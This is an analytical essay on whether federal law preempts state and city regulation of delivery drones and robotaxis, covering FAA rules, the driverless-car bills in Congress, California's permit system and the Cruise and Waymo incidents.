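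But the guidance is not law. Young deferred to the 2015 version as the agency's interpretation of its own rules, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made that kind of deference harder to obtain. A city with stronger arguments than Newton's might do better in court today.

### Power over the ground

Delivery drones need somewhere to load and recharge. The FAA accepts that states and cities may decide where aircraft operate on the ground, so a zoning board can refuse to let a company turn a supermarket car park into a drone hub. (Zoning gives cities similar power over data centres.) But the company needs the city's permission only for the hub, so a city that refuses one cannot keep out drones launched from the next town. A rule about landing sites might not stop them either, because many drones lower packages on a line or drop them while hovering.

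Amazon began drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, in 2022, and residents near the launch site complained about the noise. When the company asked the FAA in 2024 to approve many more flights, the mayor wrote to the agency about the complaints. Once the hub was open, the city had only a right to be heard. Amazon told residents that it would look for another site when its lease ran out, although no regulator had ordered it to move. Local pressure evidently influenced the company, but one less worried about its reputation could have stayed.

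The same problem has since reached the national level. In December 2025 the FAA published a draft environmental assessment of nationwide drone package delivery, which it intends to use when approving individual operators. Seventeen state attorneys general and Harris County, Texas, objected in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026). They estimate that earlier approvals allowed perhaps 500 flights a day nationwide. The draft covers up to 1,150 deliveries a day from a single hub, and the companies talk of more than 500 million a year.

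Noise is one of their main complaints. To judge how much louder a neighbourhood would become, the FAA added drone noise to the noise of other aircraft but left out road and rail traffic, which can be just as loud. It also assumed that companies would put their hubs at a distance from homes and other noise-sensitive places. But the FAA has no authority over private and commercial land, so the draft says only that the agency would "request" sufficient distance. The attorneys general oppose the draft and may be preparing to sue over it, but they are right about this. A city can require the distance through its zoning code, so the federal conclusion that noise will not be a significant problem depends partly on local governments using a power that the FAA lacks.

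Cities can also take zoning too far. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempts state and local laws "related to" an air carrier's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court reads "related to" broadly. The FAA believes the Act can protect delivery companies licensed as interstate carriers even from rules that hobbyists must obey. A zoning code that banned hubs everywhere would invite a challenge under the Act. Restricting a hub's hours is also risky, much more so than choosing its location, because the federal government regulates aircraft noise at its source and the Supreme Court struck down a city's night curfew on jets in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973).

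### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Delivery companies have needed individual FAA approvals to fly drones that nobody on the ground is watching. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine. The FAA would issue permits for lower-risk operations and certificates for the rest. Some aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load, and manufacturers would test them against industry-written standards instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates. The proposal also covers private traffic-management services for drones, according to the Department of Transportation.

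Part 108 would also require manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA reopened public comment on that provision in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and manned aircraft would avoid each other. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of December 7, 2026, for the final rule, which was still under White House review, Ryan reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

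Part 108 would reduce local power whatever its final wording on preemption. Once a company holds a federal permit to fly beyond the operator's sight, a city ban on such flights directly conflicts with federal law. The effect on rules like the Texas no-fly provisions is much less certain, and some in the drone industry, unwilling to leave it to the courts, have turned to a separate FAA proposal on restricting drones near fixed sites. A presidential order told the agency to limit the eligible sites to critical infrastructure, and the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, invited comments until July 2026. DroneXL (2026) describes a guide for commenters that recommends requesting an express clause to override state and local restrictions on flying near critical infrastructure, with a savings clause for trespass, privacy, land use and nuisance.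 Such a clause would displace much of what Texas won in *McCraw*.

Congress has, however, given state and local police more power to stop dangerous drones. The FAA cannot delegate its formal enforcement powers, so a local officer who sees a dangerous flight can investigate and report it but cannot penalise the pilot under FAA rules. In 2023 only four federal departments had authority to disable a threatening drone, and the FAA warned local police that using equipment to do so might break federal law. In December 2025 Congress relaxed this restriction in the SAFER SKIES Act, part of its annual defence bill, which lets trained state and local officers act against drones that pose a credible threat. This power is meant for rogue drones and gives a city no say over an approved delivery service that its residents dislike.

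### The safety record

Federal control gave drone pilots one set of limits to learn, wherever they fly. It is hard to say whether it also prevented accidents. The attorneys general note that the number of delivery flights so far is undisclosed, so nobody outside the companies and the FAA can calculate an accident rate. The FAA relies on operators to voluntarily report collisions with birds and other wildlife. There is also no real comparison group, because no American city has run its own drone safety rules long enough to produce one.

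On October 1, 2025, two Amazon drones hit a mobile crane almost 200 feet high near Tolleson, Arizona. One drone's battery came loose and caught fire, and local news reported that one person went to hospital after inhaling the fumes. Late in 2025, a delivery drone brought down an internet cable in central Texas, and the FAA opened an investigation. Two accidents are weak evidence about overall risk, but their causes are more informative. In both cases, a drone hit an obstacle that people on the ground had put up, and local people are likely to know about such obstacles before federal officials do.

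Newton's line-of-sight rule might well have prevented the crash in Tolleson, since a person watching the drones would probably have noticed a crane. But the rule would also have ended the delivery service, because one remote pilot oversees several automated flights at once. Amazon responded to the crash by inspecting the landscape more closely for cranes and other moving obstructions. City building departments could help at almost no cost by giving operators a list of where tall cranes are about to go up. They don't need a veto to do this, but in the FAA's view a city could not require operators to check the list, because that would be a safety rule.

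The attorneys general also raise a fire risk that the draft assessment does not address. Drones run on lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and catch fire without warning. The FAA tells airline passengers to keep spare ones in the cabin, where someone can deal with a fire, but a delivery drone has nobody on board. If a burning drone comes down in dry woodland, the local fire department may not hear about it until the fire has spread.

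## Driverless cars in Congress: a decade of attempts at one national rule

Congress gave a single federal agency authority over aviation, but it divided authority over driving between the federal government and the states. The federal government has regulated vehicle safety since the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for equipment such as brakes and seatbelts, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. The states regulate drivers by testing and licensing them, writing the traffic laws, and taking licences away from dangerous drivers.

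A driverless car does not fit this division, because the software that drives it is also part of the vehicle. Federal standards assume a human driver. One requires manufacturers to put a tyre information label on the "driver's side", which a car without manual controls does not have. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that in the first half of 2026 NHTSA proposed to reword that rule and to exempt such cars from the rules on windscreen wipers and gear displays.

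In June NHTSA also proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for these cars while keeping the existing stopping distances. It noted that the standard does not cover whether a car brakes when it should. States check this in human drivers through the driving test, but no federal standard covers it for software, and a state that tests the software is in effect testing part of the vehicle.

### How far the 1966 Act reaches

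The Act's preemption clause, section 30103(b) of Title 49 of the US Code, applies only when a federal safety standard is in effect. States and cities may then have their own standard on "the same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one, an arrangement called ceiling preemption. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court let lawsuits over trucks without antilock brakes proceed because a lower court had suspended the federal braking standard. NHTSA has no standard on how software should drive, so the Act leaves states free to write their own.

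The Act also has a savings clause, under which meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability "at common law", the judge-made law that injured people usually sue under. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, because a jury that finds a design defective has in effect set a stricter standard than the federal one.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the savings clause kept an airbag lawsuit outside the express preemption clause but did not protect it from implied preemption. The suit failed because it was an obstacle to the mix of restraints that regulators had deliberately sought. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a seatbelt suit proceed without dissent because giving manufacturers a choice of belts had not been a significant objective of the federal rule.

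In both cases the Court agreed with the government's explanation of its rule's purpose. NHTSA's stated reasons could therefore matter a great deal to people injured by driverless cars. If it issued a rule letting companies choose their sensors and said it wanted several technologies to compete, a claim that a car should have had a particular sensor might fail, as the claim in *Geier* did. The claim would probably survive if NHTSA left the choice open only to save money.

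### From 54-0 to 12-11

In July 2017 Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the first SELF DRIVE Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 54-0, and the House passed it unanimously on September 6. The bill would have barred state and local policies that placed "unreasonable restrictions" on driverless cars. It would also have gradually raised the number of vehicles NHTSA could exempt from federal standards each year from 2,500 to 100,000.

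State governments had already objected to the bill. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017), it would have extended federal jurisdiction beyond the vehicle to its operation. States had always judged whether a driver was competent, and the bill would have stopped them from regulating the operator of a highly automated car. Organisations representing governors, state highway officials and motor-vehicle administrators joined the legislatures in writing to Congress.

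The Senate version, the AV START Act, also passed its committee unanimously. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* describes how it then failed. The bill's sponsors hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Dianne Feinstein of California led the opposition, and in March 2018 her group published a letter objecting to the preemption language, weak cybersecurity and the lack of deadlines for new federal standards. Cities and safety groups also opposed the bill, and trial lawyers worried about binding arbitration, which sends an injured customer's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

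The sponsors made real concessions. They tied preemption to a safety report that manufacturers would file with NHTSA, and in December 2018 they circulated a draft with deadlines for standards and clearer language on liability. They also added the word "passenger" throughout to reassure truck drivers. Feinstein and two allies still opposed the bill, and it never reached the Senate floor. Latta tried again in 2021 with a bill that did not get through committee.

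The third attempt started with support from both parties. Latta and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a joint draft in January 2026, but Latta was the only sponsor when he introduced H.R. 7390 on February 5. Five days later the bill advanced 12-11, with Dingell voting against it. Smart Cities Dive reported this as a vote of the full Energy and Commerce Committee, but the U.S. Congress record shows that a subcommittee held the vote and forwarded the bill to the full committee. The full committee, whose members all backed the idea in 2017, has not voted on it in 2026.

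Every Democrat on the panel opposed the bill, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Smart Cities Dive attributed the opposition to preemption and to what some members considered inadequate data reporting. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Dingell (2026) asked for certainty for the car industry and a "fully functioning NHTSA" but did not explain her vote. She also told the session that she expected a bipartisan law eventually.

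### The 2026 preemption text

H.R. 7390 relies on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A manufacturer would have to describe the car's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, and how it meets a list of competencies. These include responding properly to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and obeying state and local traffic law.

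The safety case would not need government approval. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that manufacturers would certify it themselves and give it to NHTSA on request. It also raises doubts about whether the list would work as a federal standard, because the 1966 Act requires standards in objective terms and it is hard to measure whether a car responds "appropriately" to a cyclist.

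The main preemption clause would stop states and cities from prohibiting a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce any automated car for which it has developed a safety case. Preemption would therefore depend on the company's own document instead of a federal standard, as the existing clause requires. The new clause would also take effect long before September 30, 2027, NHTSA's deadline for the new standard. If NHTSA missed that deadline, it would only have to send Congress a report explaining why.

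The verbs in the clause all concern making and selling cars, not running them on a street. A state could therefore argue that it may still decide who operates a robotaxi service, and Sidley thinks the wording may let states keep some powers over cars already in use, such as revoking an operating licence. The company would answer that nobody will buy a car they aren't allowed to run. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in a 2004 case about clean-air rules for vehicle fleets around Los Angeles, saying that a manufacturer's right to sell approved vehicles means little if customers may not buy them.

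Another clause would bar states and cities from requiring manufacturers to report a "covered crash". The term includes crashes that involve a death, a hospital trip, an inflated airbag, a towed vehicle, or an injured or struck pedestrian. Manufacturers would instead report them to a national database within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later. State and local transport agencies could get access under confidentiality rules, but a city could wait a month for details of a local crash. Because the ban covers only crashes, a state could probably still require reports of the incidents that annoy cities most, such as a robotaxi stalling in front of a fire engine without hitting anything.

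Under the bill, states and cities would keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection and environmental law. The list does not include driver licensing, which has traditionally been a state power. States could also enforce requirements identical to the federal ones.

On liability, H.R. 7390 copies the 1966 savings clause almost word for word, so *Geier* would still apply. Even so, most injured people should be able to sue, because under a safety case the company chooses the design and the government takes no position on it, which is closer to *Williamson* than to *Geier*. The exception might be a claim that a car was defective because it had no steering wheel, since the bill prevents federal standards from requiring one in a fully driverless car.

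### Could a state still stop a fleet?

Two days before the vote, the subcommittee's chair, Gus Bilirakis, proposed a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). It is unclear whether the subcommittee adopted it. *Markup of 12 Bills* (2026), from the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, marks another bill from the same session as amended but not H.R. 7390, which suggests the original text went forward.

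The substitute would add one more power to the list of those saved for the states: authority over the operation of a vehicle "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of its automated driving system. This would help a state that wants to keep vehicles away from a parade or a flooded road. But a state that suspends a fleet usually does so because the software has driven badly, which is a matter of performance. A company would argue that by saving only unrelated powers, Congress meant to preempt the related ones. The state would reply that a savings clause cannot preempt anything by itself. No court has interpreted either text, so the results below are predictions based on the wording.

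| Action by a state or city | Text as introduced | With the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a permit before any driverless car operates | Arguable; likely to fall if the state grants none | Weaker, if the permit depends on how well the software drives |
| Requires a person who can take the wheel | Likely to fall | Likely to fall |
| Revokes a permit after the cars have injured people | Fair chance of surviving | Doubtful |
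| Suspends the cars' registration | Probably survives, unless it amounts to a ban | The same |
| Caps the fleet or closes streets to relieve congestion | Survives if congestion is the real reason | The same |
| Fines the company for traffic offences | Survives | Survives |

The bill would weaken states' permission power most and their condition power least. Its effect on stop power is uncertain, and a partial stop for safety reasons, such as California's 2026 freeway ban, would be a good test case. The bill would also give states an incentive to disguise their reasons, since an official who wanted dangerous cars off a street would do better to cite traffic congestion than safety.

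### Why the trucking provisions moved faster

In May 2026, a House committee voted 62-2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion highway bill. Its driverless-vehicle provisions cover heavy trucks and buses but not most robotaxis. Like H.R. 7390, it uses a safety case, but its test is clearer because it requires the truck to be at least as safe as one with a human driver.

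Its preemption is much narrower. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the bill relies on an existing procedure under which the Department of Transportation reviews state truck-safety rules individually. The department may displace a state rule stricter than the federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. A trucking company cannot use the procedure to sue a state, so a state rule stands until the department acts, which it has rarely done. In 2018 it displaced California's meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision by deferring to the agency's interpretation of the law, a kind of deference courts no longer give.

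The bill also makes concessions to the groups that stopped AV START. School buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would need a human on board. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States and hold commercial licences. Peters and colleagues add that time spent monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. The concession to trial lawyers is that the manufacturer would normally take on the human driver's legal duties whenever the system drives.

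The 62-2 vote is weak evidence that a driverless-car bill would pass easily with the same concessions, because it was a vote on a huge highway bill, and few members would have opposed roads in their districts over a subtitle on trucks. The comparison still suggests that Democrats can accept a federal safety case if the states keep most of their powers.

### Agreement on uniformity, but no law

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes national standards. Senator Ed Markey, who fought AV START, published a report in March 2026 criticising the lack of federal rules for remote operators. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that the city's leaders supported a bill for nationwide standards on emergencies. The two sides disagree about whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules than the national one, and what they should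 get in return if they are not.

Manufacturers want federal rules that states cannot exceed. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, told the January hearing that America must lead a global race and that national standards are the best way to do it. The familiar argument against a patchwork of state rules is better than this patriotic one, because a state can refuse, for reasons unrelated to safety, software that other states have accepted.

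The states' answer from 2017 still has force, because H.R. 7390 would weaken their control of the driver before any federal agency had learned to examine one. Cities want to enforce traffic law and to know what the cars are doing. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the "elimination of accountability to state and local governments" and to the lack of any duty to submit safety cases routinely. The second objection would be easy to meet, and a regulator that sees a safety case only when it asks for one may well not read it until after a crash.

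Unions oppose the bill to protect drivers' jobs. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes an industry group pushing for it that includes Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator. Trial lawyers want to keep injury cases in court. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026), an opinion column, overstates their influence by calling the industry that profits from road injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. In 2018 they were one of several opposing groups, and their stated concern was arbitration, which Congress could have addressed with a one-sentence provision.

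A better explanation is that both sides can manage without a law, so neither has had much reason to accept a compromise it dislikes. The Eno Center for Transportation observes that driverless services have spread without a federal framework. Companies can expand in states that welcome them. Opponents lose nothing by waiting, because the states keep their powers in the meantime.

Congressional procedure makes this worse. A bill that isn't urgent usually has to be attached to one that must pass, and the obvious choice is the highway bill. Senator Ted Cruz called it the perfect opportunity, while Senator Maria Cantwell wanted driverless cars kept separate. In the House, one committee handles trucking operations and another vehicle safety. In the Senate, the leaders of one committee blamed split jurisdiction for delays to the whole highway bill, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on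 highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026).

By mid-November 2026 none of the three House bills had become law. H.R. 7390 had not moved since February, and in June Peters and colleagues found no bipartisan agreement on it. The full Energy and Commerce Committee had approved H.R. 7389, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1, but that bill has no major provisions on driverless cars. It would mainly reform NHTSA's programmes, partly by setting a one-year deadline for deciding on exemptions from safety standards.

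The highway bill was also stuck, and Congress extended the old highway law to December 11 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). Democrats then won the House in the midterms. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transportation committee, said he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*), so the trucking provisions may return in some form. H.R. 7390 has worse prospects. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Democrats, who voted unanimously against it in subcommittee, will then control the House.

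### A national rule from the regulator

NHTSA could displace some state law without waiting for Congress. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that it would develop safety requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. NHTSA plans to ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a car needs, design tests for them, and finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Waymo had recently recalled thousands of cars that drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

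Once such a standard took effect, the 1966 preemption clause would apply to it automatically. If NHTSA adopted a test for stopping at school buses, no state could impose a different performance standard for it. States could still fine a company under traffic law if its car passed a stopped bus, but they would find it harder to make the company pass a tougher test before entering the state. Unlike H.R. 7390, this approach would displace state standards only for competencies that had a federal test.

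The agency's recent record suggests that the rule will take a while. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew the Biden administration's proposal for a voluntary oversight programme for driverless cars. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak. Two days earlier, a United Nations body had approved, with American support, a global regulation on automated driving, but it will not be binding in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

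Meanwhile, NHTSA is handling unusual cars case by case. In the summer it granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicles have no manual controls. By September it was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab, already on the road in Austin, met the existing standards, as Bode reported on the technology site Techdirt. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and excuses the company only from federal standards, so a state that requires a permit can still refuse one.

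## California: state permits, San Francisco's objections and the 2026 freeway ban

California requires a commercial robotaxi service to hold two state permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) authorizes the driving, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorizes the paid service. Cities issue neither permit, so San Francisco, where Cruise and Waymo launched their first services in the state, has mostly been limited to voicing its views.

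### Two permits and a letter to the city

A company must obtain three DMV permits in sequence: one for testing with a safety driver, one for driverless testing, and one for deployment. Under rules adopted in April 2026, most cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also describe its safety case to the DMV, which can consult outside experts and must be satisfied before it grants the permit. Under H.R. 7390, no federal agency would be responsible for approving a company's safety case.

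The California DMV's rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a company to apply again before its cars use a new area or type of road, so freeway driving needs its own approval.

The DMV issued deployment permits to Waymo and to Cruise, then a General Motors company, in September 2021. Passenger service also needed the CPUC's authorisation (California DMV, 2021), which requires an active DMV deployment permit (CPUC, *Draft Resolution TL-19144*). A DMV suspension therefore ends paid service too, whereas a CPUC refusal prevents a company from charging fares but still allows its cars on the road. When the DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company still needed CPUC approval before it could open in San Diego, CBS News reported.

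Companies send their requests to the CPUC as advice letters, and cities can protest those letters. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) is marked "Tier 2", which means the commission's staff can approve it without a vote by the commissioners.

California cities license taxis, but they cannot license robotaxis, which are not legally taxis. The CPUC regulates them as passenger carriers, as it does Uber and Lyft, Government Technology explains. Before deployment, the company must certify that it has told local authorities in writing which roads its cars will use, on which days and at what times. The rules do not provide for a reply, but cities may comment when the DMV changes its rules. Local transport agencies attended a hearing on the latest changes in San Francisco in June 2025, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

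San Francisco cannot decide whether Waymo operates on most of its streets, but it has more control where it owns the land or has closed a street to ordinary traffic. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Waymo needed the airport's approval to pick up passengers there and gained access to car-free Market Street in 2025 with Mayor Daniel Lurie's support.

### San Francisco's warnings and the Cruise suspension

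In 2023 Cruise and Waymo asked the CPUC to let them charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City agencies objected. The fire department told the commission in August that it had logged 55 cases of interference that year, including cars that blocked fire engines and drove through caution tape. At one fire in January, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to keep it from running over their hoses. The city's transport agency had counted several hundred unplanned stops and other incidents, some of which held up buses and trams.

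The city pieced these figures together from emergency calls, social media and its own employees' reports, because companies had no general duty to report a car that stalled without hitting anything. It could list incidents but not calculate their rate. The companies answered that their driverless cars had killed nobody. San Francisco wanted the companies to expand in stages and share better data as they did so, but it did not ask for a ban.

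The CPUC approved both requests on August 10 by three votes to one. Its process was poorly suited to the city's complaints because it centred on a plan for keeping passengers safe, while the firefighters were worried about people outside the cars. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour although he acknowledged that the data for comparing robotaxis with human drivers did not yet exist. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

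On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled toward the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired concluded that employees had tried to play the full recording but had not pointed out the dragging.

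The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 2023, citing an "unreasonable risk" to the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped driverless service in the rest of the country two days later, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

San Francisco had been right about fire engines and right that the companies' data were too limited, but its warnings were mainly about obstruction. Neither the city nor, apparently, the DMV had foreseen that a car might hit somebody, misclassify the collision and move again. Refusing the August requests would probably not have prevented the crash, because Cruise could already run driverless cars throughout the city at any hour as long as the rides were free. To prevent it, the city would have needed power over the driving itself. Using that power to keep robotaxis out would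 also have excluded Waymo, whose cars had not done anything comparable.

The suspension did not change the CPUC's approach to local objections. In March 2024 it let Waymo expand onto the peninsula south of San Francisco. Local chambers of commerce and some groups representing disabled people supported the expansion, but David Canepa, a San Mateo County supervisor, called the decision "egregious".

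### The failed bill for local control

In 2024, Dave Cortese, a state senator from Silicon Valley, proposed Senate Bill 915, which would have let cities of at least 250,000 people write their own robotaxi rules. Smaller neighbouring cities could then have adopted the same rules, but the bill would have prohibited outright bans.

Opponents raised the usual objection about a patchwork of city rules. Cortese addressed it fairly well with the population threshold, since only about fifteen California cities are that large. A ride from San Francisco to San Jose could still have fallen under two sets of rules.

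A second worry was that a city could effectively ban robotaxis by allowing only a handful. Cortese replied that any mayor who did this would face overwhelming public pushback. But many cities capped taxi numbers for decades, and passengers who couldn't find a cab seldom made it an election issue.

The analysis for the Assembly's transport committee said the bill would create "unnecessary local control" and might lead to "policing for profit", in which cities would fine robotaxi companies to raise money. It proposed amendments that Cortese thought would gut the bill, so he withdrew it. Waymo welcomed the outcome. Cortese predicted that expansion would lead to tragedies and said he would bring the bill back or support a colleague who did.

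### Police notices and emergency zones

The legislature passed a narrower bill the same year, *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), which gave police officers and emergency crews some direct authority over driverless cars, most of it starting July 1, 2026. The DMV wrote the bill's main requirements into its April 2026 rules and added enforcement powers of its own.

| Measure | What local officials can do | Limits |
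|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Police can record a traffic violation by a driverless car | No fine; the company may contest it |
| Emergency phone line and voice link in the car | Reach a remote operator within 30 seconds and have the car stopped or moved | Helps with cars individually |
| Manual override | Police and firefighters can stop or move the car themselves | Only in cars that have an override system |
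| Emergency geofencing | Tell a company to keep its whole fleet out of an area | Temporary, and only in an emergency |
| Limits on fleet size, area, road type, hours or weather | Ask the DMV to act | Only the DMV can impose them |

Police normally give a traffic ticket to the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver. An officer can now write a notice instead when the car breaks the state vehicle code or a local traffic ordinance. The company itself sends the notice to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. Under the law, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. The notices carry no fine, so police have no financial reason to write them, which addresses the committee's fear of policing for profit.

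Critics noted that AB 1777 did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to forward it, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. Under the DMV's rules, a company that fails to forward a notice can lose its permit, but the department decides whether receiving one has any consequences. A city's officers could build a record by writing a hundred notices, and the DMV may still take no action.

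Geofencing is the most important new local power because it lets officials temporarily bar the cars from an area. A dispatcher, police officer or firefighter can send the company a message that specifies the area and how long cars must stay away. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. A mayor or city council may not have this power, since the law gives it to emergency officials, though the law's list of examples of such officials is open-ended.

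The DMV's announcement says that robotaxis must leave the zone and may not enter it, but legally the company only has to send its cars that instruction. The difference matters if a car receives the instruction and cannot move. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department matched its wording to the statute after commenters complained that an earlier draft went further.

### Dark traffic lights and the Fourth of July

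On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that so many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind. Human drivers also handle dark signals badly, but they don't depend on a shared remote team.

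The second failure came on July 4, 2026, three days after the geofencing power took effect. Dozens of Waymo cars clogged the streets as more than 100,000 people came to see the city's fireworks, and some of the cars ran out of power and had to be towed. In a letter to California's transportation secretary, Lurie blamed Waymo and gaps in state oversight for much of the disruption, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The city's transport agency contributed to the disruption too, and apologised for that night's failures in bus and tram service.

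Geofencing was badly suited to the July 4 fireworks. AB 1777 defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", and the display was neither sudden nor unexpected. The fire department could have invoked the power once streets were blocked, but by then an order to leave would have been little use to cars stuck in traffic or out of battery. A company also has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages, so an official who applied on July 1 might have waited until mid-August.

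Lurie's letter said that, according to reports, the manual overrides "did not work as designed". He asked the state to require a working override, more openness from companies before, during and after big events, and proof that their systems can cope with large-scale incidents. The state would set and enforce these conditions, and Lurie did not ask for the power to set them himself.

Some residents wanted robotaxis off the streets during big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that this could work as a short-term measure but not a permanent one, because janitors still have to get home at night and emergency-room technicians have to reach the hospital. He also saw the July 4 failure as a warning, since a similar one could trap people or delay firefighters.

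On July 28 Lurie joined Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman, outside a San Francisco fire station as Mullin announced a bill to set federal standards for robotaxis. The bill is meant to stop them from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes and backing up intersections. National minimum standards would help cities in states that have done nothing about these problems.

The bill could leave San Francisco with a weaker national rule than the one Lurie asked the state for. If Congress put these requirements into a federal vehicle safety standard, the 1966 Act would displace any stricter California version unless the bill allowed one. California's own law on driverless cars also gives way to conflicting NHTSA regulations.

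Trevellyan (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* that the council made this call in September, after reports of robotaxis impeding emergency crews. The council could pass a resolution asking for safeguards but could not require a permit or cap the fleet.

### The freeway ban

Waymo started offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami while it worked on the problem. In June, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported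 that the company was returning to freeways by July 29.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow every lane at once. Video shows one officer swerving in front of the Waymo to hold it back.

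The DMV issued its order on November 11, and it became public on November 17. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo may not run a car without a human driver on any California freeway, even for testing. It can still test there with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and its service on other streets continues.

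According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The finding concerns construction zones, but a DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the encounter with the Highway Patrol also contributed to the order.

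Waymo pointed out that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it cites a low overall crash rate. Neither fact refutes the DMV's main point, that the same failure had come back after a restriction, a recall and a software update. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed may kill a worker the first time it hits one, so it would be odd to wait for a collision before calling the hazard imminent.

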